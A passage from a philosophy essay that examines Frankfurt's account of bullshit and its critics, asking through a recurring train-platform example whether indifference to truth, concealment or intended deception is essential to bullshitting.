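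Carson's examples of careful speakers only partly support Hicks, Humphries and Slater. The politician and the student care a lot about whether their statements are true. If they are bullshitting, then a person can bullshit without being indifferent to truth, and the general definition of bullshit as indifferent speech is too narrow. Indifference might still be enough for bullshit, but it would not be necessary.

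Stokke and Fallis tried to meet this difficulty by changing what the bullshitter is indifferent to. In their 2017 account, he doesn't care about contributing a true or a false answer to the question under discussion. The politician cares whether her remarks about the Constitution are true, but she doesn't care whether they answer the question about *Roe v. Wade*. Jörg Meibauer, a linguist, instead denies that evasive speakers of this kind are bullshitting. He keeps Frankfurt's requirement of concealment. On his definition, a bullshitter asserts something insincerely with a loose concern for its truth, doesn't want his hearer to notice this, and expresses more certainty than he should. Cal expresses too much certainty, but he doesn't want to hide anything from the traveller, so Meibauer's definition seems to exclude him.

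*What's Wrong with Bullshit* adds cases in which the speaker is careful about the truth and does answer the question. The comedian Sebastian Marx jokes about a French menu that described fish and potatoes as "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". Whoever wrote it chose words that fitted the food and would not have used them for venison. A student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet may write on his CV that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity". The CV may be an attempt to mislead, but the menu barely is, since experienced diners can work out what they will get.

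If the menu is bullshit, then bullshit requires neither indifference nor deception. People certainly use the word this way, but such examples make it less clear that everyone in the debate is discussing the same thing. Frankfurt could reply that he never meant his account to cover menus. At most, Carson's cases remove a general reason for thinking that Cal must be deceiving someone if he is a bullshitter. Cal is indifferent to truth and the traveller believes him, and none of Carson's speakers is much like that.

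### Bullshit that nobody hides

Kenyon and Saul agree that bullshit doesn't need deception, but they think Frankfurt also misdescribed the indifference. They argue that liars seldom care about the truth for its own sake. A man who lies in court about his company's taxes cares about staying out of prison. He can stay out only if the jury doesn't learn certain things, so he has to pay close attention to what they will believe. An honest witness also pays attention to what the jury will believe, but wants them to learn the truth. Kenyon and Saul conclude that the bullshitter differs from both because he lacks concern for his audience as seekers of truth. He doesn't care whether what he says gives them a basis for learning it.

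They believe this definition fits the Fourth of July orator better than Frankfurt's own, because the orator might be careful to say only true things and still not care what his audience believes. Under the new definition, the student who tells the dean "I did not cheat" is also a bullshitter. She knows her statement is false, but she isn't trying to make the dean believe it or to help him learn anything. She says it because the dean punishes only students who confess.

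Cal is clearly a bullshitter on this definition, since he doesn't care whether the traveller ends up knowing where the train stops. But the definition may also cover too many other people. Suppose a station announcer checks every announcement before he reads it out, because he would lose his job if he made mistakes, but doesn't care whether any passenger is listening. He cares no more about his audience than Cal does. Kenyon and Saul could reply that he does care about giving passengers a basis for true beliefs, if only for the sake of his wages. Otherwise they would have to call his reliable announcements bullshit.

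Kenyon and Saul's definition doesn't mention concealment, so it allows for what they call bald-faced bullshit. The bald-faced bullshitter doesn't intend his audience to believe him, doesn't try to hide that he is bullshitting, and may even advertise it. Kenyon and Saul suspect that Frankfurt never considered such people, much as writers on lying took a long time to notice bald-faced lies.

Boris Johnson is one of Kenyon and Saul's examples. In June 2019, while he was campaigning to become prime minister, an interviewer asked him what he did to relax. After a few false starts, he said that he made models of buses. He took old wooden crates that had held two bottles of wine and painted passengers on them, "enjoying themselves on a wonderful bus". Hardly anyone believed him. Johnson must have known whether he had such a hobby, but Kenyon and Saul think that he didn't really care whether anyone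 took the story seriously. He also had no need to invent a story, because the question was an easy one of the kind that helps politicians seem likeable.

Johnson had supported the Brexit campaign whose bus carried a notorious slogan, and some people suspected that he told the story to fill internet search results for "Johnson" and "bus" with something harmless. Kenyon and Saul take no position on this. If the suspicion is right, Johnson was open about his indifference but hid his purpose, the reverse of what the carpet salesman does. If a bullshitter has to hide his indifference, then Johnson was not bullshitting about the buses, even if he had a hidden agenda. That conclusion seems strange, since he made up a hobby on camera.

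The second example is Donald Trump's claim to the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada. In a fundraising speech in March 2018, Trump said he had made the claim with no idea whether it was true. Speakers rarely admit so plainly that they did not care whether what they said was true, and Kenyon and Saul call this an exceptionally clear case of bullshitting.

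Trump's claim to Trudeau about the deficit is less clearly a case of bullshitting in the open. Trump made his admission later, to different people, so it does not show that he was being open with Trudeau at the time. Cassam thinks Trump's main aim was presumably to make Trudeau believe there was a deficit. Kenyon and Saul find this implausible, because advisers would have told Trudeau the trade figures before the meeting, and even Trump must have realised that Trudeau would not take his word for it. But they think Trump may well have wanted his supporters to believe the claim and to admire him for confronting a troublesome ally with it.

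This is why Kenyon and Saul define bullshit in relation to *an* audience. A speaker can make one statement to several groups and have different intentions towards each. If they are right about Trump, he was bullshitting Trudeau, whose beliefs he had no hope of affecting, but not the supporters, whose beliefs he was trying to influence. They call what he told the supporters a deceptive lie. On the traditional definition it was not a lie, for the same reason that Ben's answer wasn't.

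Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, had at least three audiences when he insisted that Trump's inauguration had drawn a record crowd. Reporters had seen the photographs, so Spicer can't have expected to persuade them. Some of the public trusted the White House and might have believed him. Another audience was Trump, and Kenyon and Saul think Spicer was showing him loyalty by repeating something so obviously untrue. They argue that an authoritarian leader can also gain from obvious falsehoods. When Trump displayed a map of a hurricane's path that someone had visibly altered with a marker pen, he showed his critics that he didn't need to bother deceiving them, and supporters who disliked those critics could enjoy the insult.

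What Cal's answer on the station platform hides also depends on who hears it. Suppose a friend standing beside Cal knows that neither of them has looked at a timetable. Cal's "Yes, it does" hides nothing from the friend, but the traveller hears the same words in the same voice and takes them for a real answer. Cal did not arrange for only one of them to see through him.

Kenyon and Saul also make a more general argument. They find "a curious tension" between Frankfurt's conviction that there is obviously a great deal of bullshit and his conviction that bullshitters always try to conceal what they are doing. If being caught had serious consequences, it would make sense for people to hide their bullshit, but then it should not be so easy to see.

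Frankfurt has a good reply, which is that the bullshitter attempts to deceive us, and attempts often fail. He opens his essay by remarking that most people are rather confident that they can recognise bullshit, as we would expect if many bullshitters were bad at hiding it. Everybody knows that there are pickpockets at large railway stations, but this doesn't mean that pickpockets are happy to be noticed. We may also know that there is plenty of bullshit and still fail to spot much of it when we hear it.

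The visibility of bullshit proves little by itself. Kenyon and Saul have a stronger argument when they point to speakers who carry on after everyone has seen what they are doing. If bullshit depended on concealment, we would expect these speakers to stop, as a pickpocket does when he sees people watching him. In 2021 Trump told a conservative conference about its straw poll, "If it's bad, I say it's fake", and that if it was good he called it the most accurate poll ever. The audience laughed. It would be far-fetched to say that he was trying to hide his attitude to polls from the people he was describing it to. One might object that he was admitting to bullshit rather than producing it. But he could go on dismissing bad polls in front of the same people, and it would be odd to say that his dismissals had stopped being bullshit because he had told them how he decided what to say.

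Bald-faced bullshit therefore gives us a fairly strong reason to reject Frankfurt's claim that every bullshitter attempts to deceive. But we can't infer from it whether Cal deceives the traveller, because Cal is not bald-faced. He makes no effort to hide or show his indifference, and the traveller doesn't see it.

### Carelessness and responsibility

Briciu goes further than the other critics and removes the speaker's attitudes from the definition altogether, in two steps. The first replaces indifference to truth with disregard for evidence. In an example he borrows from Stokke, Lisa is planning a fishing trip with friends. One of them says she hopes the fishing is good there, and Lisa, who has no idea, exclaims, "The fishing there is outstanding!" Lisa cares whether this is true, since she badly wants it to be, but she says it without regard for evidence. Briciu agrees with Stokke that many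 of us would call it bullshit.

The second step replaces indifference with carelessness. Briciu imagines a mother who does her own research on the internet instead of asking a doctor, and then tells people that vaccines cause autism. She cares about truth and evidence but has no idea what good evidence looks like. For Briciu, indifference is an attitude, whereas carelessness is a failure to take care of something one ought to take care of, so a person may care very much about not passing on a virus and still forget to take precautions. On Briciu's definition, a speaker bullshits if and only if he is careless about the evidence for what he states or implies.

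Frankfurt gave this view some support when he told Cohen that a piece of bullshit repeated by an honest person is still bullshit "as he repeats it", because whoever started it was indifferent. If the traveller tells his wife that the train stops at Ely, he sincerely passes on Cal's bullshit. Briciu would judge the traveller by whether he had taken enough care himself, and the traveller probably had, since asking someone on the platform is a reasonable way to find out.

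Briciu explains why carelessness matters by appealing to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity with rules. One rule is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." When people follow rules, onlookers can draw conclusions from what they do. Someone who walks off with a suitcase entitles witnesses to assume it is his. Likewise, someone who gives a plain answer entitles his hearer to assume he has evidence for it. If he lacks evidence, he can withdraw that entitlement with a word such as "apparently" or "perhaps".

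This account fits Cal very well. He gave a plain answer with no evidence and no "perhaps", so he is a bullshitter, and he misled the traveller about his grounds. Briciu reserves "deceive" for intentional acts and concludes that bullshit is a form of misleading speech, which may or may not be intentional. Ben meant to create a false impression, so his bullshit is also deceit, but Cal's is not. The account also explains why the traveller could fairly complain that Cal spoke as if he knew, even if Cal had never considered what the traveller would think.

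The same charge would apply to many honest people. If Dee relied on last month's timetable because she hadn't looked at the date, she was careless about her evidence, so Briciu would have to say that she was bullshitting. Most of us would say that she made a mistake. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* raises a similar objection to accounts that blame bullshit on poor inquiry. John believes whatever he hears in television documentaries. If he repeats a claim that homeopathy cures cancer, we may well call it bullshit, but if he repeats a claim that homeopathy does not work, we don't, although he took the same care in both cases. Briciu accepts that his definition makes bullshit very common, since everyone is careless about evidence from time to time. But by treating Dee's slip and Cal's indifference as the same thing, he loses the distinction that Frankfurt's Wittgenstein cared about, between somebody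 who tried to get it right and somebody who didn't.

Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, returns to the speaker's attitude, but as an attitude toward the "discursive responsibility" that she argues speakers have for what they say. This responsibility usually leads speakers to care about truth. Liars have to assume it, while bullshitters are indifferent to it. Bullshitters can be indifferent because people tolerate them in a way that they do not tolerate liars. Frankfurt had noticed that we tend to turn away from bullshit with "an impatient or irritated shrug" where a lie would outrage us, but he left the explanation "as an exercise for the reader". Kenyon and Saul answer that bullshit sometimes offers its audience something else, such as amusement. Zubia Landa looks for the sources of the tolerance in the context, how the speaker constructs his utterance, and his social position.

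On her account, Dee is not a bullshitter even with the wrong timetable, provided she takes responsibility for her answer and would be sorry to learn it was wrong. Ann has to present herself as answerable for what she says, or her lie won't work. Cal gives no thought to being answerable. He can also get away with it easily, because he is a stranger on a platform and will be gone by the time the traveller realises he has been carried past Ely. Zubia Landa says bullshitters often exploit such circumstances. Ben might choose to show off to strangers for this reason, but Cal merely benefits from the circumstances. If Cal gave the same idle answer in a railway uniform, the traveller would have someone to complain to and would be much less inclined to let the matter go.

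## The view that deception is essential and indifference is not

Reitsma keeps the deception in Frankfurt's account and drops the indifference to truth, which is the reverse of what defenders of soft bullshit do. He proposes that one very common kind of bullshitting is deceptive insinuation. Unlike a liar, the bullshitter gets across the falsehood he wants his hearer to believe without stating it.

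Reitsma finds this idea in Frankfurt's example of the man who lies about the money in his pocket. If the man uses an ingratiating tone because he also wants his victim to think he is sincere, he is bullshitting as well as lying, since he never states that he is sincere. The Fourth of July orator never states that he is a great patriot either, but he picks lines that will make people think so.

The proposal explains why bullshitters are hard to catch. An accused bullshitter can often reply, accurately, "I never actually said that!", and his accuser then has to show what he meant to convey. Reitsma also thinks it explains why Frankfurt's bullshitter has more freedom than a liar, since a liar can only assert the opposite of what he believes, while there are many ways to suggest that a pill is safe. This second explanation is less convincing. A man lying about where he was at noon can name many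 places, while Mary had to find a true remark that would hide her evening with Valentino. Frankfurt's bullshitter is free because he doesn't care whether his remarks are true, and an insinuator who does care loses much of that freedom.

### The advertisement for a diet pill

Reitsma's main example is a television commercial for an untested weight-loss pill. Three people at an advertising agency, Ed, Winnie and Edwina, make the commercial. Ed and Winnie know it gives a false picture. When somebody asks Ed whether the commercial is accurate, he feels cornered and says the pill "has met the most rigorous scientific standards". Nobody asks Winnie. Edwina has never wondered whether the pill works or whether scientists have vetted it. She has thought only about which words and images will sell it.

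On Reitsma's account all three are bullshitting, because all three helped to insinuate that the pill is safe and effective. Only Ed lies, and he does so when he answers the question, not in the commercial. Only Edwina is indifferent. Ed presumably wouldn't take the pill himself or let his children take it, so he cares whether it is safe. If bullshitting required indifference, Ed and Winnie would not have been bullshitting when they made the same commercial as Edwina, and Reitsma sees no reason to accept that.

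Frankfurt could answer that Ed is indifferent in the sense that matters, because he cares whether the pill is safe but not whether his commercial is true. Stokke and Fallis suggest that a speaker is not guided by the truth if he would say the same thing, for the same reasons, whether he believed it or not. Ed would have made the same commercial to sell the pill if it had passed every trial. By this test, he and Winnie are as indifferent as Edwina, though they know more than she does.

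Reitsma also argues that Frankfurt contradicts himself. Frankfurt calls indifference the essence of bullshit, but he also says that a liar must think he knows the truth and that bullshit "requires no such conviction". Reitsma takes the second remark to mean that indifference is optional. But a speaker can have a belief and still be indifferent. In Reitsma's own example, an orator idly believes that God founded the United States as a beacon to others, although neither God nor America matters much to her. Frankfurt can consistently say that a bullshitter may or may not have a view about what he says, but must not care.

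### Indifference about pills and indifference about everything

Reitsma calls Edwina's indifference "local". She doesn't care what is true about one pill, but she may care a great deal about baseball trivia, the history of Dutch football or what her children think of her. "Global" indifference would extend to everything she believed. Reitsma thinks Frankfurt's phrase "indifference to how things really are" blurs the two. Frankfurt's warning that bullshitters may lose the habit of attending to the facts suggests somebody whose indifference is nearly global. Edwina has not lost that habit, since she has carefully studied what viewers will believe.

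On Reitsma's account, a globally indifferent speaker could not bullshit, because to deceive people she needs some beliefs, at least about what she is trying to make them think. But Edwina has no belief that the pill is untested, so it is not obvious which falsehood she is knowingly conveying. Reitsma answers in a note that Edwina must be aware "at some level of consciousness" that she is being insincere. She wants to sell pills, so she has almost certainly noticed that she needs to seem to know what she is talking about.

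Edwina therefore counts as a deceiver because of what she conveys about herself. Someone who accepted Carson's looser definition of deceiving, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the false claim, could say that she also deceives viewers about the pill. Reitsma does not argue this way, which makes his next argument harder to defend.

### Bullshit about children, policies and dinner

Reitsma considers whether Frankfurt's remark about the bullshitter's enterprise means that bullshitters always try to plant a false belief about themselves. The orator does this, and so does a plagiarist who hands in a copied essay and hopes the professor will infer from the empty list of works cited that he wrote it. But Reitsma thinks people can bullshit about almost anything. They act as though an unserious policy proposal is serious, or as though their rather disappointing children are highly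 accomplished. A woman may act in front of her peevish ex as though her parents really want him at Thanksgiving dinner. Winnie is bullshitting about the pill as well as about her own knowledge of science.

Frankfurt had allowed for such examples when he discussed Black, seeing no particular reason "why humbug may not be about other things". But he held that such a speaker also misrepresents his own mind. Suppose a mother tells her dinner guests that a famous university has written to her son, and leaves out that the letter was a rejection. The guests are wrong about the son and also about her, because they suppose that she is sharing good news in good faith. She may not care what they think of her, but if they knew what she was doing, her remark would fail. Reitsma's examples show that a false belief about the speaker need not be the bullshitter's main aim, but they don't show that he can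 succeed without one.

There are exceptions, such as the poker player, from whom nobody at the table expects good faith. Similarly, a viewer may think advertisers will say anything, but assume that a regulator would have stopped the commercial if the pill were untested. The commercial then deceives him about the pill, although he doesn't expect good faith from Winnie. A speaker has to misrepresent his good faith only when his hearer relies on his word, as hearers usually do.

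Reitsma could accept most of this. He remarks that if Frankfurt means only that bullshitters are always insincere, this follows trivially from the fact that they deceive and adds nothing to the definition. Mukerji and Mannino (2022) point out in *Deeper into Argumentative Bullshit* that insincerity doesn't separate bullshitters from liars either.

But insincerity matters more to Reitsma's account than he acknowledges. The carpet salesman says that the wool is Welsh without caring whether it is. He isn't lying, because he doesn't believe that the wool comes from somewhere else. He isn't insinuating that it is Welsh, because he says so outright. Unless he is also hinting at something else about the carpet, Reitsma can call him a bullshitter only because he misrepresents himself, by insinuating that he believes what he says or has some reason to believe it. The same is true of any indifferent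 speaker who simply states a claim.

### Speakers who are careful about the truth

Ed was a doubtful example of a bullshitter who isn't indifferent. Florian Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* has better ones. It collects cases of "truth-tracking" bullshit, such as the French menu and the typist's CV. In another, a man who once gave a speech in the street outside a United Nations building writes on his CV that he presented his work in front of the UN. He is careful to write only what is literally true, and he would not make this claim if he had spoken outside a supermarket, so he is guided by the truth in a way that Ed was not. But he also hopes employers will picture a hall full of delegates. Carson's evasive politician was careful about the truth too, but she could succeed without deceiving anybody. The man with the CV bullshits by deceptive insinuation without being indifferent, which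 is the combination Reitsma needs.

Cova considers and rejects the reply that this man cares about the truth only because he is afraid of being caught, and that a bullshitter is someone who does not care about it for its own sake. This definition would include a student who gives correct answers only to get a good grade, and a scientist who checks his evidence scrupulously only because he wants a Nobel Prize and knows his theory must be true to win one. It would also include nearly every liar, since people seldom lie for the pleasure of it.

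Cova does not conclude that bullshit is deceptive insinuation, because it can be hard to say what bullshit insinuates. In a cartoon by the French artist Gotlib, a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name misleads him, but Cova doubts that names like this imply any precise claim beyond a general impression.

Cova defines bullshit by a fault in the claim rather than by the speaker's indifference. A claim is bullshit if it seems to be an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or the speaker presents it as one, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find it much less interesting. It may turn out to be meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with evidence, or irrelevant. The speaker's state of mind makes no difference, so a sincere believer in homeopathy can produce bullshit.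 Some lies are also bullshit. If a cheating husband says he had lunch with Bob from Accounting, he is only lying, but if he says he had lunch with Barack Obama, his lie is also bullshit.

Cova defines *bullshitting* separately, and this definition does depend on the speaker's state of mind. A bullshitter cares more about the general impression he makes than about getting people to believe particular claims, and he knows he has no good reason to think that what he says warrants that impression. Cova adds the second condition, which he calls "a certain modicum of dishonesty", because an honest applicant with an excellent record also wants to impress. On these definitions a person can bullshit without producing any bullshit, as a fake expert may when he repeats a few memorised facts that are all true and new to his audience.

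Ben is bullshitting on this definition, because he wants to pass for a seasoned traveller and knows that an invented answer is no evidence that he is one. But if the train does stop at Ely, his answer is probably not bullshit, because it is as useful as it seemed. His dishonesty is also milder than deceiving someone about how well travelled he is. If he were a seasoned traveller who happened not to know this line, the impression would be true, but his answer would still do nothing to justify it. Cal is not bullshitting, because he is not trying to make an impression.

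### Mary, Bea and Cal

If all deceptive insinuation is bullshitting, then Mary was bullshitting when she told John about Valentino's mononucleosis. Most people would say only that she misled him. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, distinguishes misleading, bullshit assertion and lying because they damage a speaker's credibility in different ways. We can trust someone who misleads us to assert only what she believes, whereas we can trust a bullshitter only not to assert what he believes to be false. John can still rely on Mary's exact words if he watches for what she leaves out, but the traveller cannot rely on what Ben says.

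Briciu classes deliberate false insinuation with lying, as deceit about the facts, but he also describes insinuations that are bullshit. A friend asks Bea whether a man called Smith has a girlfriend. Bea neither knows nor cares, but she wants to seem well informed, so she replies, truthfully, that he has been visiting New York a lot. Like Mary, she gets a claim across without stating it, and she shares the carpet salesman's indifference to whether the claim is true.

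| | States the claim | Insinuates the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is false | Ann, about the train | Mary, about Valentino |
| Does not care whether it is true | The carpet salesman, about the wool | Bea, about Smith |

Reitsma's distinction groups Mary with Bea, while Frankfurt's emphasis on indifference groups Bea with the salesman. There is a practical reason to prefer Frankfurt's grouping. If John sees through Mary, he learns that she has been with Valentino, just as a traveller who sees through Ann learns that she thinks the train doesn't stop. But someone who sees through Bea or the salesman learns nothing about Smith or the wool.

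The boundary between stating and insinuating is also open to dispute. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, notes that some theorists want to count some of what speakers only imply as asserted. If they are right, and the commercial in effect asserts that scientists have vetted the pill, Winnie may have lied without being asked a question.

Cal's plain "Yes, it does" suggests that he knows about the train. But for Reitsma a bullshitter insinuates "wittingly and deceptively", so Cal is a bullshitter only if he intends his tone to suggest that he knows. Reitsma argues that Edwina must realise she needs to seem knowledgeable because she wants to sell pills, but Cal isn't selling anything. Reitsma also expects that if someone asked Edwina whether she had made sure the pill was safe, she would either lie, as Ed did, or notice that she had read no medical studies. Cal could just say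 he had no idea.

Reitsma does not claim to capture every meaning of "bullshit", and he allows that indifference may play a larger part in others. But he describes even the "Frankfurt-style" bullshitter as a deceptive insinuator with an unusually deep indifference to truth. Cal would not count as one either, unless a person can intend to sound as if he knows without thinking about how he sounds.

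## Whether seeming earnest amounts to deceiving

Cal gives no thought to how he sounds. But he has been asking and answering questions all his life, and he knows perfectly well how people take a plain "Yes, it does". Perhaps that knowledge makes him a deceiver even though he has no plan. The argument for saying so has four steps:

1. A speaker who asserts something normally gives his hearers reason to think that he is trying to say what is true.
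2. An indifferent speaker is not trying to say what is true.
3. He knows that his hearers will think he is.
4. So he deceives them about what he is doing.

If this is right, then every indifferent speaker who seems earnest, and whose hearers believe him, deceives them about what he is up to, as Frankfurt said bullshitters try to do. Trump would still not have deceived his laughing audience in this way when he told them how he judges polls, because they did not think he was trying to be accurate.

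The conclusion does not follow from the other steps. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause him to have a false belief, and the steps establish only that the speaker causes one knowingly. So the argument must also assume that anyone who knowingly causes a false belief does so intentionally. Most of the difficulty about Cal lies in that assumption, and in what it means to say that he "knows" how the traveller will take him. It also isn't obvious that Cal asserts anything, or what exactly the traveller gets wrong.

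### Whether Cal asserts anything

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan explained in 1977 why assertions give hearers a reason to trust the speaker. On their account, which Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker asserts something only if he believes the conditions in which he states it justify his hearer in thinking that he accepts it and that he means to help the hearer see that he does. They apply this to a case of Kant's, in which a thief takes a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money. If the man replies that he has none, he asserts nothing, because he does not think the thief is justified in expecting the truth from him.

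Cal has no such excuse. Strangers on platforms ask each other about trains because they expect honest answers, and Cal would agree if asked. He need not have this in mind as he speaks, just as he need not think about English grammar. So he asserts that the train stops, provided that a belief he would readily acknowledge is enough for Chisholm and Feehan's definition.

Bernard Williams's definition causes more trouble. For Williams, a person who asserts something either expresses his belief in it or intends his hearer to think he believes it. Cal has no belief about Ely to express. If he also has no intention about what the traveller will take him to believe, he has not asserted anything, even though he answered the traveller's question. Insisting that Cal must have had the intention, since he made an assertion, would avoid this odd result only by settling the question in dispute by definition.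 It seems better to say that Williams had sincere speakers and liars in mind, and that his definition doesn't cover people like Cal. Stokke's account, on which a speaker proposes to add something to the common ground, includes them.

Charles Fried held that a speaker who asserts something gives an implicit "warranty", a kind of promise that it is true, and intends his hearer to believe it because of that promise. Cal may lack that intention, but he could still have made the promise, since people often commit themselves without thinking. This would explain why the traveller has a grievance against Cal, but it would not show that Cal deceived him. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it, and later breaks a rule about pets, has broken his word to the landlord without deceiving her.

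David Simpson described a liar as someone who "insincerely invokes trust". The liar openly presents himself as believing what he says, and uses the trust this wins him to get a falsehood across. Ben does something like this. But the traveller already trusts Cal when he walks up to him, a stranger, and asks, and Cal accepts that trust without having tried to get it.

The argument is only that assertions "normally" give hearers a reason to think the speaker is trying to say what is true, and there are exceptions even among serious remarks. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", both may understand him to mean that she does not want to see anyone. Harris (2023), in *The Wrong of Bullshit*, imagines a woman at the funeral of an uncle she secretly despised, who offers his family her condolences without considering whether she is sorry. Harris counts this as bullshit,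 but the family has little reason to conclude anything about her feelings, because nearly everybody at a funeral says the same. There is no such custom for answering questions about trains.

One might object that the traveller should not have trusted a stranger, but gullible people can be deceived too. Harris describes the view of early Indian Buddhist philosophers that another person's word is never enough for knowledge, since even the best-qualified speaker may be momentarily careless. They recommended accepting what people say provisionally and claiming to know it only after checking. By this standard the traveller should have looked at the board. But the argument requires only that Cal's answer gave him some reason to believe that Cal was trying to tell him the truth.

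### What the traveller is wrong about

Frankfurt denied that bullshit essentially misrepresents either the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. Lies misrepresent those things "by virtue of being false", he wrote, whereas bullshit need not be false. That is a good reason to think bullshit need not misrepresent the train, but a poor reason to think it need not misrepresent what the speaker believes about the train, because a true remark can give a false impression of the person who makes it. Like Frankfurt's man with money in his pocket, Cal conveys that he believes what he says. He doesn't, so the traveller is wrong about him even if the train does stop.

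A person can deceive someone about what he himself believes without deceiving them about anything else. Mahon gives the example of Maximilian, a crime boss who secretly thinks that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant. Maximilian tells Alessandro that there are no informants in the organisation. He doesn't expect Alessandro to believe this, since Alessandro would know better, but he wants Alessandro to think that Maximilian believes it. So the traveller could have been deceived even if the only mistake is about what is in Cal's mind. But Cal, unlike Maximilian, has no use for the other person's mistake.

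Not every indifferent speaker misleads people about his beliefs. Suppose Cal has half-noticed the departures board but would have said yes anyway. The traveller is right to think that Cal believes what he said, and if the train stops, the traveller is right about that too. His only mistake is to think that Cal said yes because he believed it, and would have answered differently if the board had shown something different. That dependence on the board is what makes an answer worth having. Relying on Cal is like reading a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time.

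This supports Frankfurt's view that the mistake common to all cases is about what the speaker is doing. Some indifferent speakers believe what they seem to believe, and some even have good grounds for it, but none is doing what he seems to be doing. Frankfurt went too far only if he meant that bullshitters never misrepresent their beliefs. Most of them probably do, because people who don't care whether something is true seldom form a view about it.

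People can answer honestly with little effort or interest. A man who gives a clerk his address while thinking about lunch may not care whether the clerk ends up with the right one. But he would have given a different address if he had moved house, so what he takes to be true controls what he says. Cal's answer lacks this connection, and that is a better reason to say he is *not trying* to say what is true than his lack of effort or interest.

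The same point helps with another of Harris's examples, a job applicant who is careless about accuracy because her nerves are frayed. Harris says that she is indifferent, though not deliberately, to whether her answers are true. She might be, but she might also be trying to remember which year she left her last job and getting it wrong because she is tired. In that case the interviewers are right that she is trying to answer accurately, and are wrong only about how well she is succeeding. Frankfurt distinguished Pascal's supposed fault from a careless mistake for the same reason.

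### Intended, foreseen and unnoticed impressions

Cal's answer gave the traveller a false belief about what Cal is doing. Whether Cal deceived him depends on how that belief was related to what Cal had in mind. The story allows several possibilities, but only the last fits Cal exactly as he was first described.

| What happens in Cal's mind | Does he deceive the traveller about himself? |
|---|---|
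| He answers in order to sound as if he knows | Yes |
| He needs the traveller to believe him so that he can get something else | Yes |
| It strikes him that the traveller will believe him, and he answers anyway | Probably |
| He realises only afterwards, and says nothing | Not by answering, but perhaps by keeping quiet |
| It never crosses his mind | No |

A man who answers in order to sound as if he knows is Ben, or somebody very like him, though he may do it reluctantly. Chris Heffer describes a professor who has had no chance to prepare a lecture and bullshits her way through it. Heffer thinks she knows she is bullshitting but does not intend to. Harris replies that she is hiding her ignorance from the students to protect her authority, so Heffer can at most mean that she had not planned to bullshit or does it unwillingly. Harris seems right, because people intend many things that they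 wish they did not have to do.

Relying on a false impression is harder to recognise, because the speaker may not think of himself as creating one. Suppose Cal wants to get back to his newspaper. If he says "No idea", the traveller may ask who would know, or start a conversation about the railways, whereas "Yes, it does" will send him away satisfied. Cal has no wish to be thought knowledgeable and will have forgotten the exchange by tomorrow. But his plan works only if the traveller takes his answer for a real one, so he intends the traveller's mistake as a means of getting some peace.

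This Cal has a small hidden purpose, so he is no longer a plain indifferent speaker. Many people probably give answers like his to end a conversation quickly, though it would be easy to call those answers thoughtless. On Carson's definition, a deceiver need not think the claim false, so Cal may also deceive the traveller about the train. He gets the traveller to believe that it stops, without believing so himself, and it may not stop. If a deceiver must believe the claim false, Cal deceives the traveller only about himself.

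A person can rely on seeming earnest for good reasons. Harris imagines a father who thinks that nobody can know whether there is an afterlife. His daughter's dog has died, and he comforts her by describing where it is now. For the moment he doesn't care whether any of it is true, but he has to hide this from her, because the story won't comfort her if she knows he is making it up. He deceives her about what he is doing, though Harris thinks he may deserve praise for it. Whether someone deceives is a separate question from whether he does wrong, so neither the father's kindness nor Cal's being annoying settles whether either of them deceives.

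According to Harris, Frankfurt later made reliance part of his definition. In *On Truth* (2006), he described bullshitters as people who hide their indifference *in order to manipulate* their hearers' opinions and attitudes. The 1986 essay does not say this explicitly. If this aim is part of the definition, the man with the newspaper is a bullshitter, but someone who merely notices that the traveller will believe him is not.

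#### When the speaker sees it coming

Suppose Cal realises, as he starts to answer, that the traveller will think he knows about the trains. He says "Yes, it does" anyway. The traveller's mistake serves no purpose of his, and he would not mind if the traveller realised that he doesn't know.

Many philosophers would deny that Cal intends the traveller's mistake. A man who runs for a train knows that he will end up out of breath, but he doesn't run in order to be out of breath. Followers of Jeremy Bentham say that a person intends, at least indirectly, whatever he foresees as a certain result of what he does. Their opponents say that he only consents to such a result, but they don't usually say that he brings it about *un*intentionally. This leaves the definition of deceiving unclear. Cal deceives the traveller if "intentionally" in that definition only rules out accidents, but not if it means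 "on purpose".

Chisholm and Feehan's account supports the broader meaning. On their view, a liar asserts something he does not believe, in conditions that he thinks justify his hearer in supposing he believes it. He need not aim to cause the hearer's mistake. Mahon observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the deception in such a lie is, strictly speaking, "foreseen and not intended". Fallis explains that, on this view, you lie only if you expect to deceive someone about what you believe.

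But foreseeing that one will cause a false belief is not enough for deception. Suppose Dee lives two hundred miles away but has the local accent, which she picked up from her mother. She knows the traveller will take her for a local as soon as she speaks, and she tells him about the train anyway. She has knowingly caused a false belief, yet nobody would say she had deceived him. So the assumption behind the argument is false as it stands.

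Perhaps a speaker deceives when he foresees a false belief that he is himself *inviting* his hearer to hold. This narrower assumption does better because it distinguishes Dee from Cal. Dee never gave the traveller her word about where she lives, and he drew his own conclusion from her accent. Cal gave his word about the train, and someone who gives a plain answer invites hearers to believe that he is trying to say what is true.

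In Mahon's version of a standard example, a witness gives false evidence at the trial of a violent criminal because he is afraid of being killed, but he does not intend anyone to believe him. Jennifer Lackey has argued that such speakers are intentionally deceptive, and Fallis that they are not. Suppose that the witness hopes the jury will see through him but expects that it won't, and that the jury acquits. If the jurors later learned the truth, they would surely say that he had deceived them, though they might forgive him because of the threats. Cal has much less at stake, and he could have avoided causing the false belief by saying "No idea". If he foresaw that belief, it is hard to find a reason for denying that he deceived that would not also apply to the witness.

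Lawyers disagree about a related question, whether deceit requires an intention to deceive. In *Lies, Recklessness and Deception*, Hoyano argues that both precedent and policy are against recent statements by the Supreme Court of Canada and the British Columbia Court of Appeal that a plaintiff suing for deceit must prove this intention. The legal dispute is only a partial guide to Cal, because intentions are difficult to prove. A court may therefore have good reason to hold people liable for reckless statements without deciding whether recklessness is a way of deceiving.

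#### When the speaker realises too late

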